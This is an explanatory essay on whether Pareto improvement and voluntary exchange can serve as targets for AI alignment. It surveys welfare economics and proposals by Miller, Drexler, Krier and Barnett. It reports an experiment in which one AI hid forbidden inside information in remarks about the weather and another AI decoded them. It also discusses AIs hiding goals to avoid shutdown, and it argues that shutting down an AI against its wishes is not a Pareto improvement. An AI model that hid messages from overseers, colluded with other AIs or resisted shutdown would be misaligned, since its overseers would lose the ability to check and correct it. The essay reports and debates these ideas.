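# The limits of Pareto improvement and voluntary exchange as targets for AI alignment

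## What are Pareto improvements and voluntary exchange?

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off, each by their own preferences. The term, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), comes from welfare economics, the branch of economics concerned with whether one state of affairs is better than another for the people in it. A voluntary exchange is a deal that each party was free to refuse and chose to accept. Economists have long connected the two ideas because a deal that both sides freely accept probably helps them both.

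Some writers on artificial intelligence propose using these two ideas to define alignment, which roughly means that an AI acts as people would want it to. Under this definition, advanced AI is aligned when its dealings with people are voluntary and leave everyone better off, or at least no one worse off, by their own standards. The proposal is appealing because nobody has to settle first what a good life or a good society is.

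### One trade in numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a particular person ranks one thing above another. The ranking doesn't measure how good either thing is in itself. A person can also be indifferent, ranking two things equally. Economists usually add that rankings must be consistent, so that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In a standard example of why this matters, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each trade up. A dealer can swap her A for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with her original stamp and 30 cents less. Calling someone "better off by her own preferences" therefore requires that her ranking not be circular.

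Suppose Ana owns a bicycle that she values at $50, meaning that she is indifferent between keeping it and having $50 instead. Ben values it at $90 and buys it from her for $70. Ana is $20 better off because she received $70 for something worth $50 to her. Ben is also $20 better off because he paid $70 for something worth $90 to him. If nobody else cares who owns the bicycle, the sale is a Pareto improvement.

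A sale at $51 or $89 would also have been a Pareto improvement. At $50, Ben gains $40 and Ana gains nothing. This still counts on the usual definition, though Ana would have little reason to sell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, definitions differ on whether everyone must gain or some people can stay where they are, and on whether gains are measured by preferences or by a notion of well-being.

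A state is Pareto-efficient when no further Pareto improvement is possible from it. Ana and Ben were not in such a state before the sale, but they are after it, at least with respect to the bicycle, because Ben would want at least $90 to part with it and Ana would pay at most $50 to get it back. A change can lead to a Pareto-efficient state without being a Pareto improvement. If Ben had stolen the bicycle, the result would also have been Pareto-efficient, for the same reason, but the theft would not have been a Pareto improvement because it would have left Ana worse off.

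A textbook example from CORE Econ's *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* shows that the Pareto comparison can leave outcomes unranked. Anil and Bala each choose between integrated pest control and a pesticide called Toxic Tide. If both choose pest control, each gets a payoff of 3. If both choose Toxic Tide, each gets 2. If only one uses Toxic Tide, that one gets 4 and the other gets 1. Moving from (2, 2) to (3, 3) is a Pareto improvement. Moving from (3, 3) to (4, 1) helps Anil and hurts Bala, so neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other. Every outcome except (2, 2) is Pareto-efficient, but Anil and Bala will end up at (2, 2) if each decides alone, because Toxic Tide gives each of them a higher payoff whatever the other does. They need an agreement to avoid that outcome.

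Economists have names for the other parts of a deal like Ana's:

- The baseline is the state of affairs with which we compare an outcome to judge whether someone is better or worse off; here it is the day on which Ana keeps her bicycle, though the right choice of baseline is often in dispute.
- The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails: for Ana the bicycle, for Ben his unspent money.
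- The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates over the disagreement point, which the parties divide between them; here it is $40, and the price determines who gets how much of it.
- An externality is an effect of a deal or action on someone who did not agree to it and whom nobody compensates or charges for it, such as the loss to a neighbour who used to borrow the bicycle.

### From a choice to a gain

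A bystander sees Ben hand over $70 and ride away, but nobody can see Ana's valuation of 50 or Ben's of 90. Concluding that both are better off requires an inference, and its main premise is that people accept only what they expect to benefit them.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic account of voluntary exchange in the essay *Capitalism and Freedom* (reprinted in 1981). Friedman held that there are fundamentally only two ways to coordinate large numbers of people, central direction and voluntary cooperation, and that voluntary cooperation rests on the possibility that both parties to an exchange gain. He imagined several self-sufficient Robinson Crusoe households, each on its own island, that come into contact and can then specialise and trade. Friedman argued that no household can lose by this, because each can always go back to producing for itself. The argument requires each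 household to be really free to refuse and, in Friedman's phrase, "reasonably well informed". Few people in a modern economy could go back to self-sufficiency, but Friedman argued that they are protected because workers can turn down one employer for another and customers can go to a different shop.

Even when both conditions hold, the inference supports only an expected gain. Ben may find out next week that the frame is cracked. The encyclopedia entry *Markets and Economic Theory* (2013) accordingly describes the parties to an exchange as better off "in expected terms". An article at the online library Econlib adds that people learn from each exchange whether their expectation was right, and repeat it or refuse it next time. So buying the same bread every morning for ten years is much better evidence of a gain than buying one used bicycle.

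One way to shorten the inference is to define preference as choice. The American economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938, hoping to rid economics of mental states altogether. If Ben's preference is simply what he picks, nobody has to infer it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not follow him and continued to treat a preference as a ranking in someone's mind that choices give evidence about. Samuelson's definition also makes it harder to draw conclusions about welfare, because "Ben got what he preferred" would only mean "Ben chose it", which leaves open whether Ben gained.

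Philosophers disagree about that question too. Some hold that being well off consists in having your preferences satisfied, and others that satisfied preferences are only evidence of being well off. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* makes this distinction and defends the first view for preferences that are properly informed. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) deny that preference satisfaction and welfare are the same thing, because people sometimes prefer things for the sake of others, and sometimes prefer what is worse for them because they have their facts wrong. So it takes several steps to infer that Ben is better off because the $70 changed hands: from his choice to his preference, from his preference to what he expects, and from what he expects to how things turn out for him. In an ordinary sale of an ordinary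 bicycle, all of these steps are fairly safe.

### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem of economics gives conditions under which the billions of trades in an economy, each good for the two people in it like Ana and Ben's, add up to something good overall. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put the theorem into its modern form in the 1950s. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield restate it for AI researchers in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018): if markets are complete and perfectly competitive, voluntary trading produces a Pareto-efficient result.

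Suppose that trading has finished and someone proposes to reshuffle the goods so that Ben is better off and nobody is worse off. Ben's new bundle of goods must cost more than he could afford at market prices, because otherwise he would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they had to spend, because if an equally good bundle had been cheaper, they could have bought it and used the leftover money for something extra. Together, the new bundles must therefore cost more than everything that everyone owned at the start. But a reshuffle only moves the same goods around, so their total value at the same prices cannot change, and no such reshuffle exists. In symbols, with p for the prices, e for what each person started with and y for each person's bundle after the reshuffle, the argument requires Σ p·y > Σ p·e, which is impossible because Σ y = Σ e.

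Each person could also have kept what they started with. Nobody therefore ends up worse off than before, and no opportunity for mutual gain is left unused.

The argument needs each of its assumptions. Markets are complete when people can trade everything they care about, including goods to be delivered in the future and effects on third parties. Without this, a reshuffle could help Ben by changing something that never had a price. Nobody has market power, so each person takes prices as given and cannot raise them by holding goods back. Everyone has the same information, so the bundle Ben thinks is the best he can afford really is the best. There are no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the people affected, bargaining with them and enforcing the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Markets* (2013) notes that the strict conditions never hold in practice.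 Economists mostly use the theorem as a reference point. When a real market does badly, they look for the assumption that failed.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call the market outcome "a form of alignment" because it brings what separate people do into line with what they jointly value. They add that people's values do not count equally in it. Someone who brings little to the market has little weight in the result. According to the second welfare theorem, perfect markets would reach any final distribution a society wants if they began from the right starting distribution of resources.

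### Doing without comparisons between people

Pareto improvement is a more cautious standard than the one earlier welfare economists used. They followed the utilitarians in judging one policy better than another if it produced more total satisfaction, and this gave them a famous argument for redistribution. They argued that the more income people have, the less they value another pound, so a pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Moving a pound from rich to poor therefore raises total satisfaction, as long as production doesn't suffer.

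In his 1932 *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins argued that comparisons of satisfaction between people rest on convention. If two observers disagree about whether a man prefers n to m, they can ask him or watch him choose. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking won't help, because A and B may each claim the greater satisfaction and neither can look into the other's mind. A society may have good reasons to treat its members as equally capable of satisfaction, but it has not discovered this as a fact. The theory of exchange doesn't need such comparisons, because it uses only each person's own ranking.

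A generation before Robbins, Pareto had argued that social scientists should limit themselves to rankings because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. After Robbins, most economists came to regard comparisons of satisfaction between people as unscientific and turned to the Pareto criterion, according to the survey *philosophy and economics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the criterion was the only principle the "new" welfare economists of the 1930s had left.

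The bicycle shows what they gained by it. Ben's 90 and Ana's 50 are sums of money. They don't show that Ben would enjoy the bicycle more than Ana does; he may just be richer. To call the sale a Pareto improvement, though, nobody has to know. It is enough that Ana ranks the $70 above the bicycle and Ben ranks the bicycle above the $70. (The surplus of $40 is likewise a sum of money, and it would be a mistake to read it as an amount of happiness.)

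Robbins did not think that any of this made market outcomes good. He wrote that there is "no penumbra of approbation" around the theory of equilibrium, and that showing an arrangement satisfies demand most fully does not show that anyone should bring it about. Many later economists have treated Pareto efficiency as free of value judgments, and philosophers have repeatedly challenged this view. Whichever side is right, people who want AI systems to pursue Pareto improvements go further than Robbins did, because they are recommending that such improvements be made.

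### Goal, constraint or description

An alignment target is what people want an AI system, or a society containing AI systems, to aim at or respect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind the term to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be quite sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. The paper also repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might follow: people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use the term more narrowly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, where it means a data structure that engineers can turn into an objective function, the formula whose value a model learns to increase during training. The Pareto standard belongs under preferences on Gabriel's list, but it includes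 the preferences of everyone affected, not only those of the person giving the orders.

A standard can be used in different ways, and the most familiar is as a goal. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), much of the AI safety literature treats preferences this way, as something for a system to infer and then optimise. An AI agent (a system that acts, bargains or trades, for a person or for goals of its own) with Pareto improvement as its goal would look for people like Ana and Ben and arrange sales between them. It would need a further instruction about the price, because every price between $50 and $90 gives a Pareto improvement and the standard does not rank those prices. More generally, a system needs a single quantity to maximise, but the Pareto comparison leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, so a designer has to add weights for the different people.

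A standard can also work as a constraint, a limit on how a system may pursue some other goal. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) uses this structure with different content, making competence the objective and factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness the bounds. Voluntary exchange easily fits the role of a constraint. An AI agent that buys bicycles for a shop could maximize the shop's profit, so long as it never took a bicycle whose owner had refused to sell. An agent that did nothing would satisfy this constraint, but it would fail if its goal were to produce Pareto improvements.

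Finally, the standard can be used to describe how a whole society develops. No single system has to aim for it, just as no trader in the first welfare theorem is trying to make the economy efficient. The Foresight Institute's *What to Expect From This Game*, a chapter from a book on cooperation between humans and future artificial minds, argues that because people tend to consent only to moves they expect to benefit from, voluntary interactions gradually move civilisation in directions that are better for everyone by their own standards. The chapter offers this as a rule of thumb, which can hold even if many individual trades turn out badly. A constraint on an AI agent is stricter, because the agent has to meet it in each deal.

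## Why would anyone make them the target for AI?

The rule of thumb that voluntary interactions gradually leave everyone better off comes from *Gaming the Future*, a Foresight Institute book by Mark S. Miller of the software company Agoric, Christine Peterson, the institute's co-founder, and Allison Duettmann, its chief executive. They make the fullest case for voluntary exchange as a way of living with advanced AI. Other writers reach similar views from different starting points. The engineer Eric Drexler starts from the prospect of enormous wealth, the policy researcher Séb Krier from the falling cost of making deals, and the essayist Matthew Barnett from the fact that people often work well for employers whose values they don't share.

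### Many minds and no common scale

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann begin with disagreement. Philosophers have argued about what is valuable for as long as there has been philosophy, and in *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, the authors add that an answer that suited humans might not suit other kinds of mind. So they look for rules that would let minds with different goals get along, whatever the goals turn out to be. Their argument goes roughly like this:

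1. People want different things, their wants will probably drift further apart, and artificial minds may want things that seem alien to humans.
2. Nobody has a scale for adding up gains and losses across very different minds, so nobody can tell whether a change that helps some and hurts others is good on balance.
3. Voluntary moves tend to be "Pareto-preferred", which is the authors' term for Pareto improvements.
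4. A player who expects others to use force has a reason to strike first, so even the prospect of force is dangerous.
5. As long as each player is small compared with the rest, it does better in the long run by dealing voluntarily than by weakening the rule for everyone.
6. People should therefore bring AIs into a framework of voluntary dealings among many parties, and should not stake the future on a single AI with the right values.

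On the lack of a common scale they go further than Robbins did, since people can at least guess how a stranger feels by imagining themselves in the stranger's place. An AI with a different architecture and history may give them nothing to go on except what it chooses. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann think that choices are enough to design rules with. This is a real advantage over any plan that needs an agreed list of human values first, because a rule against taking things without the owner's consent works without such a list. (It does need a list of who owns what.)

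The strongest argument for these targets is about force. Suppose Alice plans something that will help her a great deal and hurt Bob a little. Bob will try to stop her. Alice expects this, so she has a reason to weaken Bob beforehand. Bob can work that out too, so he has a reason to act before she does. This is known as a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. Similarly, if one nuclear-armed country believes that another will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if nobody could ever build such an AI. The AI's values hardly matter, because a rival government can't easily inspect them but can see that it's about to lose any say in what happens. So the argument counts against a benevolent all-powerful AI almost as much as against a malevolent one.

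Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, an updated chapter of the book, uses the idea of a Schelling point to explain why a powerful AI might keep to voluntary dealings. A Schelling point is a solution that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to pick it. If two strangers must each write down a claim to part of $100, and both get nothing when the claims add up to more than $100, most people would probably write $50. Duettmann argues that dealing by consent is becoming a Schelling point for civilisation. A player might gain now and then by cheating, but cheating weakens the norm, and everyone else can then cheat too.

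The authors accept that this breaks down if one player grows so large that the rest of the world isn't much bigger. Otherwise, they think people need not worry about what AIs want, because an AI that craves resources is harmless if it can get them only through deals that others accept. That's true, but the proposal then depends nearly entirely on making theft, fraud and violence impossible or unprofitable for very capable systems, which is why the book has separate chapters on physical defence and computer security. It replaces the problem of giving one AI the right values with the problem of keeping every AI in check. This may well be a good trade. People have centuries of practice at keeping each other in check, and the authors point to the US Constitution, whose framers divided power because they didn't expect their rulers to be perfectly good.

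They worry about how well the practice will carry over to AI. They think much of civilisation's stability depends on humans being bad at hiding their motives. They describe an experiment by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI had unfavourable inside information about Microsoft that it was not allowed to disclose, although it could talk about the weather. When asked for investment advice, it wrote about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI decoded the remark and changed its recommendation. Systems that can hide messages from a human observer in this way could also agree to stop checking each other.

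The authors also hedge their claims about voluntary dealings. In the overview chapter, they call relying on voluntary dealings a "good heuristic" and say that voluntarism makes cooperation possible but doesn't bring it about. Duettmann concedes in a footnote that some exceptions justify violating voluntarism, but adds that people can often find a voluntary way to make the same improvement. She aims to avoid the worst outcomes, which she calls "depessimizing", and doesn't claim that consent leads to the best one.

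Supporters point out that about nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day around 1820, compared with about one in ten in 2015, and that violent deaths have fallen over the long run. But these gains came in societies that also had taxes, compulsory schooling and public sanitation. The figures fit the view that trade makes people better off, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from voluntary exchange.

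The authors use Pareto improvement to describe where a society drifts when its members can refuse each other, not as a goal for any AI to maximise. They say that civilisation has a direction of growth, as a plant grows towards light, but no utility function (a formula that ranks every outcome), and that it's safer without one. The duty to accept a refusal constrains each member, human or artificial.

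All of this assumes that many AIs will have comparable power. Krier, Nenad Tomašev and three co-authors defend a version of that assumption in a paper whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Séb Krier, continued* (2025). They argue that general intelligence might first appear in groups of individually limited agents with complementary skills, and that safety researchers have neglected this "patchwork" hypothesis. They ask readers to take it seriously but don't predict that it will prove true.

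Even with many AIs, consent to each deal may not be enough. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) also doubt that getting one system's objective right will solve much. They imagine three AI reservation services in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings so that their users always get a table. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner. Each system has done its job, and they are in the same position as Anil and Bala with their pesticide. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that designers should ask which arrangements last once humans and AIs adapt to each other, and how a society picks a good one from the many that would. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann would probably agree, since they say that the biggest problems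 arise where everyone would prefer another state of the world but can't coordinate to reach it. Their answer is better contracts and institutions, so their programme starts from the constraint of consent.

### The argument from abundance

Drexler's argument concerns the people, companies and governments that might fight over what AI produces. He set it out in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and again in 2024 under the same title in his newsletter, AI Prospects. A "Paretotopian" future is one that a very wide range of people today would strongly prefer to the present. Duettmann (2024) writes in the updated *Gaming the Future* that Miller and Drexler originally worked out the key ideas together.

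Dividing a fixed stock of resources is a zero-sum game, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Drexler asks what happens when the stock is about to grow a thousandfold. He has two actors, A and B, who share one unit of resources, and he assumes for illustration that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so that each doubling is worth the same. If both start with 0.5, an actor who ends up with q gains ln(q/0.5). The gains then come out as follows:

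| Total after growth | A's share | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | 90% | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 7.50 | 5.30 |

If the total grows by half and A takes 90% of it, B falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and has a strong reason to fight. B needs a third of the new total to break even. If the total grows a thousandfold, B needs only 0.05% of it to break even, and a tenth would make B 200 times richer than before. Almost any division is then a Pareto improvement, so it is far easier to find a deal that nobody would go to war to prevent. But the standard doesn't determine which of those deals to choose, just as it didn't determine the price of Ana's bicycle.

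In both cases, A gains 0.59 in utility by taking 90% instead of half, because 90% of any total is 1.8 times half of it, and ln 1.8 is 0.59. So logarithmic utility alone doesn't imply that abundance makes people less greedy.

Drexler addresses this in a footnote, using the example of someone who has $100,000 a year to spend. Under the logarithmic formula, going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as getting $200 million instead of $100 million. Most people would care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a windfall that had already changed their lives. Drexler concludes that the value of a bigger share depends on how much people have when they decide, and that a formula that leaves this out is unrealistic over such large ranges.

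This is plausible for personal spending, but less so for a government that wants to be stronger than its rival or an AI agent that wants as much of something as possible. If A values every unit equally, taking 90% gives A an extra 0.6 units after the small expansion and an extra 400 after the large one, so growth gives A a much stronger incentive to be greedy.

Drexler's other reason for restraint is that a party that tries to take nearly everything risks a conflict it might lose. The logarithmic figures do support this argument where fighting could destroy the growth itself. Suppose A can have an equal split for certain or try for 90%, and a failed attempt destroys the growth and leaves A with its original 0.5. After 1.5-fold growth, the attempt is worthwhile if A has more than a 41% chance of success (0.41 ÷ 0.99). After thousandfold growth, A needs more than 92%. If a failed attempt instead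 leaves A with 10% and B with 90%, A needs about a 73% chance in both cases, so abundance makes no difference. Drexler has in mind wars that could destroy the growth, and mentions global destruction as one possible result.

The growth also has to come as a single prospect. Drexler puts normal world growth at around 3.5% a year, which would grow the economy 1.5-fold in about 12 years and a thousandfold in about 200. If AI fits those 200 years of growth into the period that governments plan for, governments face the lower half of the table. If the same growth arrives in 17 steps of 1.5-fold each, they face something like the upper half 17 times, and greed may look attractive every time. Drexler says that a series of small decisions isn't the same as one large one.

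He acknowledges other gaps. Some people want status or power over others, and a thousandfold increase in goods can't give everyone more of those. He also sets aside the upheaval such powerful technology would bring. In a later retrospective, AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that abundance addresses the motive for conflict but leaves security unsolved. He thinks security would require states to have weapons that can only defend and ways to verify what their rivals are doing. He also accepts "coercive diplomacy", meaning pressure on adversaries to recognise their own interests. He therefore doesn't require every step towards his preferred future to be voluntary, though that future may be a Pareto improvement.

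Drexler uses the standard as a goal for human policy. He regards AI as a resource that people direct, so no AI system in his scheme needs to have Pareto improvement as its own goal or be a party to the deal. He also relaxes the definition, so that in a Paretotopian outcome *almost* everyone is better off and *almost* no one is worse off. With eight billion people involved, it's hard to see how he could do otherwise, but the relaxed definition no longer guarantees that nobody loses.

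### When bargaining becomes cheap

Drexler's governments might settle because there is so much to divide. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity, is interested in the many small deals that people never make because they are too much trouble. Krier's September 2025 essay, *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining were cheap and easy.

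Suppose Ben would pay $20 to rehearse with his band on a Saturday evening, and Ana next door would put up with the noise for $5. A deal would create a $15 surplus, but it requires an awkward conversation that each would pay $10 to avoid, so they never talk. Either Ben plays and Ana suffers, or the neighbourhood adopts a rule against noise that also applies on the evenings when Ana is away. Krier thinks governments have made so many blunt rules because bargaining has always been too much trouble.

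Krier's remedy is a personal AI agent for everyone, which he describes as a tireless representative of its user. Through long use, the agent learns that its user will tolerate loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, or will share a car if it adds less than ten minutes to her trip. It then finds the other people involved, bargains with their agents and checks that everybody keeps to the agreement. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer's agent offers a person a lower premium if her own agent will steer her away from sugary purchases. A soft-drink company's agent immediately offers her a discount on a healthier drink to avoid losing her as a customer. Krier extends the scheme to pollution and to property owners who hold out for absurd prices, and he leaves it to law and democratic choice to decide which rights people start with.

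For some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would have the agents vote instead of pay, with each person's vote counting equally regardless of wealth. He would also have governments or charities provide basic agents for people who can't afford them, much as public defenders represent people who can't pay a lawyer. Voting makes the scheme fairer to the poor, but it also means the scheme is no longer purely voluntary exchange, because residents who lose a vote have to live with the result.

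The state has a large role in Krier's proposal as the "framework guarantor". It defines property, runs the courts that enforce the agents' contracts, and protects people from violence. It also prohibits some things outright, because nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen, and no price would cover the damage. Krier compares the limits on an agent to Russian dolls. The law is the outermost, followed by the terms of the company that provides the agent, and within those the user can shape the agent as she likes. Voluntary exchange is thus a constraint on how the agent pursues its goal, which is to do well for its user. It must do so through deals that other people's agents accept and the law allows.

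Krier's optimism depends on agents staying loyal. He expects competition to keep them loyal, because users will abandon an agent as soon as they notice it serving someone else, and he thinks switching costs are falling towards zero. That is open to doubt, because an agent is valuable for what it has learned about its user over the years, and she loses that if she can't take it with her. Krier says users should control this information, but companies have an obvious reason to keep it. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by economists, also predicts that AI agents will cut transaction costs dramatically, with results that depend on whether agents work inside one platform or across several.

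One reader of Krier's essay raised a different problem, that some transaction costs are useful. Writing a job application without AI takes an evening, so it shows an employer that the applicant is fairly keen. Now that applicants can use AI to write hundreds of tailored applications with almost no effort, employers learn much less from each. AI interviewers may restore some of that information, but the reader saw an arms race with no obvious winner.

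The idea nevertheless appears in public research. In a programme thesis for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Obadia (2026) describes an era in which AI agents act as people's "faithful representatives" and cheaply negotiate and verify agreements for them.

### Serving people without sharing their values

Krier's agents each represent a user, whereas Barnett was writing about AIs that may have goals of their own. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"* (2024), Barnett pointed out that an AI might try to do this because it values the same things for their own sake, or because it gets something in return.

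He illustrated the second possibility with a standard example in AI safety, the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. Someone hires it, and it does the work properly and spends its wages on paperclips. Both sides gain, even though the employer has no interest in paperclips and the AI doesn't care about the employer.

Barnett thought this kind of alignment would be much easier to achieve. An AI that shares human values might have to share them almost perfectly, because a small error in a very powerful optimiser's goal can make an enormous difference to the world, but an AI that trades needs only a setting in which trade benefits it. Barnett imagined AIs that own property and sell their labour under a system of law, while people live on their capital and on government welfare. He believed that much of the disagreement about how hard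 alignment is comes from disagreement about whether such unequal parties can trade.

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied that Barnett should not call the trading AI "aligned", since in Byrnes's terms it is a misaligned AI that cooperates because cooperating serves its interests. Barnett answered that by this standard a restaurant's staff are misaligned with its customers, yet people still eat out in peace. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also has a practical side. The hired paperclip maximiser, unlike an AI that shares a person's values, has no reason to help once it stops gaining from the arrangement. Whoever relies on it therefore has to maintain wages, laws and alternatives that keep cooperation in its interest for as long as it exists.

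The two kinds of alignment also overlap more than the paperclip example suggests. Barnett conceded that AIs might still need some cultural assimilation and a disposition to seek compromise and avoid violence. Another commenter, titotal, proposed treating shared values as a spectrum, and thought the trading world would be fine if AIs at least shared the value of not killing anyone. If so, designers who rely on trade still have to give AIs a few values, though far fewer than a complete theory of the good would require.

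Barnett turned the distinction into a policy in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). An AI that people can shut down or modify at will has a reason to hide any goals those people dislike. He argued that it could pursue most goals openly if the law let it own property and make contracts. He wanted to combine such rights with continued controls, and admitted that his argument wouldn't apply to an AI that valued stealing for its own sake. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make the legal case at length in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that such basic rights favour peace because trade creates value and violence destroys it, but they say the rights are no "panacea" and also consider imposing legal duties on AIs.

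In these proposals, nobody programs an AI to seek Pareto improvements. Voluntary exchange describes the society Barnett hopes for, and the law constrains the AIs from outside. Barnett also thinks the AIs' preferences may matter morally. He called it arbitrary to put human preferences ahead of those of similarly sophisticated AIs, and in *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025) he questioned the common assumption that preventing human disempowerment should be the main aim. Miller, Peterson and Duettmann likewise count artificial minds among the players whose own standards matter. Whether a change is a Pareto improvement therefore depends on whose preferences count. If an AI's preferences count, shutting it down against its wishes is not a Pareto improvement, no matter how much safer everyone else would be.

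## Better off compared with what?

Before people can call a change a Pareto improvement, they have to decide whose preferences count and choose a baseline. When Ana sold her bicycle, the baseline was easy to choose because keeping the bicycle was her present situation, the result of refusing Ben's money and, presumably, what she had a right to. With advanced AI, a person's present situation, the result of refusing an offer and what the person has a right to may be three different things.

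Suppose Clara, a translator, earns 100 a year. A company launches an AI translator, breaking no laws, and most of her customers switch to it. Her income drops to 40 and is heading for 30 next year. The company then offers her a job checking the AI's output for 50. She is free to refuse, and she accepts. Suppose also that she would have reached 110 by next year if nobody had built the AI, and that on some theory of justice she has a claim to 80, perhaps because the company trained its system on her old translations. If income is all she cares about, whether the job leaves her better off depends on the comparison:

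| Baseline | Clara's income there | With the job at 50, she is |
|---|---|---|
| Her present state | 40 | 10 better off |
| No deal | 30 | 20 better off |
| Her state before the AI | 100 | 50 worse off |
| The future without AI | 110 | 60 worse off |
| A rightful share | 80 | 30 worse off |

Clara's preferences and the facts of her life are the same in every row, so studying them more closely can't show which row is right. Choosing a row requires a moral judgment about which of her losses someone should be held responsible for. So even a proposal that has no theory of what is good needs some view about what people are entitled to.

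### A baseline that moves

The present state is the easiest baseline for an AI agent to use, because the agent can observe it. But measured from that baseline, everyone who makes a deal in Clara's story gains, even though Clara ends up with half of what she had. Her customers prefer the AI translator, the company makes money, and Clara prefers 50 to 40. (Whether she can object to the deals between her customers and the company is a question about third parties.) Her baseline had fallen from 100 to 40 before anyone made her an offer.

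This can happen again. If the company's next model takes 60% of her new income and the company then offers her a 25% raise, her income falls from 50 to 20 and then rises to 25. Each round halves her income. After five rounds she earns about 3, even though she freely accepted five deals that each raised her income by 25%. An agent that compared each deal only with the present state would find nothing wrong with any of them.

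Miller, Peterson and Duettmann would probably reply that Clara also gains as a customer, since AI makes many things cheaper. That's a good reply if the figures are sums of money, because if prices fall by three quarters, 50 buys twice what 100 used to. But if the figures already stand for what she can buy, she has lost half of it, even though she consented to each deal.

One remedy is to set the baseline at people's incomes on a fixed date, so that the company must leave Clara with at least 100. But the same rule would have protected candle makers against electric light. It would also protect Clara's 100 if she had earned it through a cartel that kept other translators out. And incomes from 2026 are a poor guide to what anyone should have in 2060, when many of the people affected will have been born after 2026.

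Comparing with the future without AI avoids some of this, since it accounts for the customers Clara would have lost anyway. It is also the comparison many people have in mind when they ask whether AI is making them worse off. But nobody can observe that future, so someone would have to forecast decades of medicine, war and economic growth without AI.

The computer scientist David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, uses this kind of baseline for safety in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), an outline of the research programme now called Safeguarded AI. He would score an AI's plan lower the further it took the world from a status quo in which no powerful AI acts. He notes that this gives the AI an incentive to make the world match its forecast of the status quo. If the forecast is that Clara will translate a novel next spring, the AI scores better by making sure she does. Dalrymple's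 remedy is to have the AI treat human decisions as too uncertain for any single forecast, so that its best way to limit the divergence is to leave people alone. This may work as a safety measure, but an AI that is so unsure what Clara would have done can't determine how well off she would have been, which is necessary to test for a Pareto improvement.

### Threats and offers

A designer who drops Pareto improvement and asks only that an AI deal with people voluntarily still needs a baseline. A rule like "make offers, never threats" doesn't mention anyone's level of welfare, but the American philosopher Robert Nozick showed in a 1969 essay, "Coercion", that the difference between an offer and a threat also depends on a baseline.

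The teaching notes *Coercion* (2026) set out Nozick's distinction between threats and offers. A person makes a threat by proposing to leave someone worse off than in the normal course of events if they don't comply, and an offer by proposing to leave them better off than that if they do. Suppose a man in a boat tells a drowning swimmer that he will pull him out for $10,000. The same proposal is a threat to let the swimmer drown if people normally rescue drowning swimmers, and a generous offer if they normally row past.

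"Normal" might mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick described cases in which these differ. In one, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, but Nozick thought it was a threat because the owner shouldn't beat anyone. In another, a dealer who always sells an addict a dose for $20 announces that from now on the addict must also beat somebody up. Compared with what ought to happen, this is an offer, because the dealer shouldn't be supplying drugs at all. Nozick still considered it a threat, because the addict could normally expect the dose for $20 alone.

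*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* points out that Nozick used the moral baseline for the slave and the usual one for the addict. He suggested covering both cases with one rule, which is to use whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The slave would rather not be beaten, and the addict would rather pay the old price. The rule is sensible, but choosing it means deciding to protect the person who has to respond to the proposal, and someone who cared more about the proposer's freedom could reasonably choose another.

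The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought the usual course of events was too unstable to serve as the baseline. In his example, from the companion handout in the *Coercion* series, a merchant raises prices. The customers are worse off than they were, but the merchant has only made them a worse offer. The usual course of events also changes with time. A month later the new price is the usual one, and a small discount on it looks like a favour, much as 50 looks like a raise to Clara.

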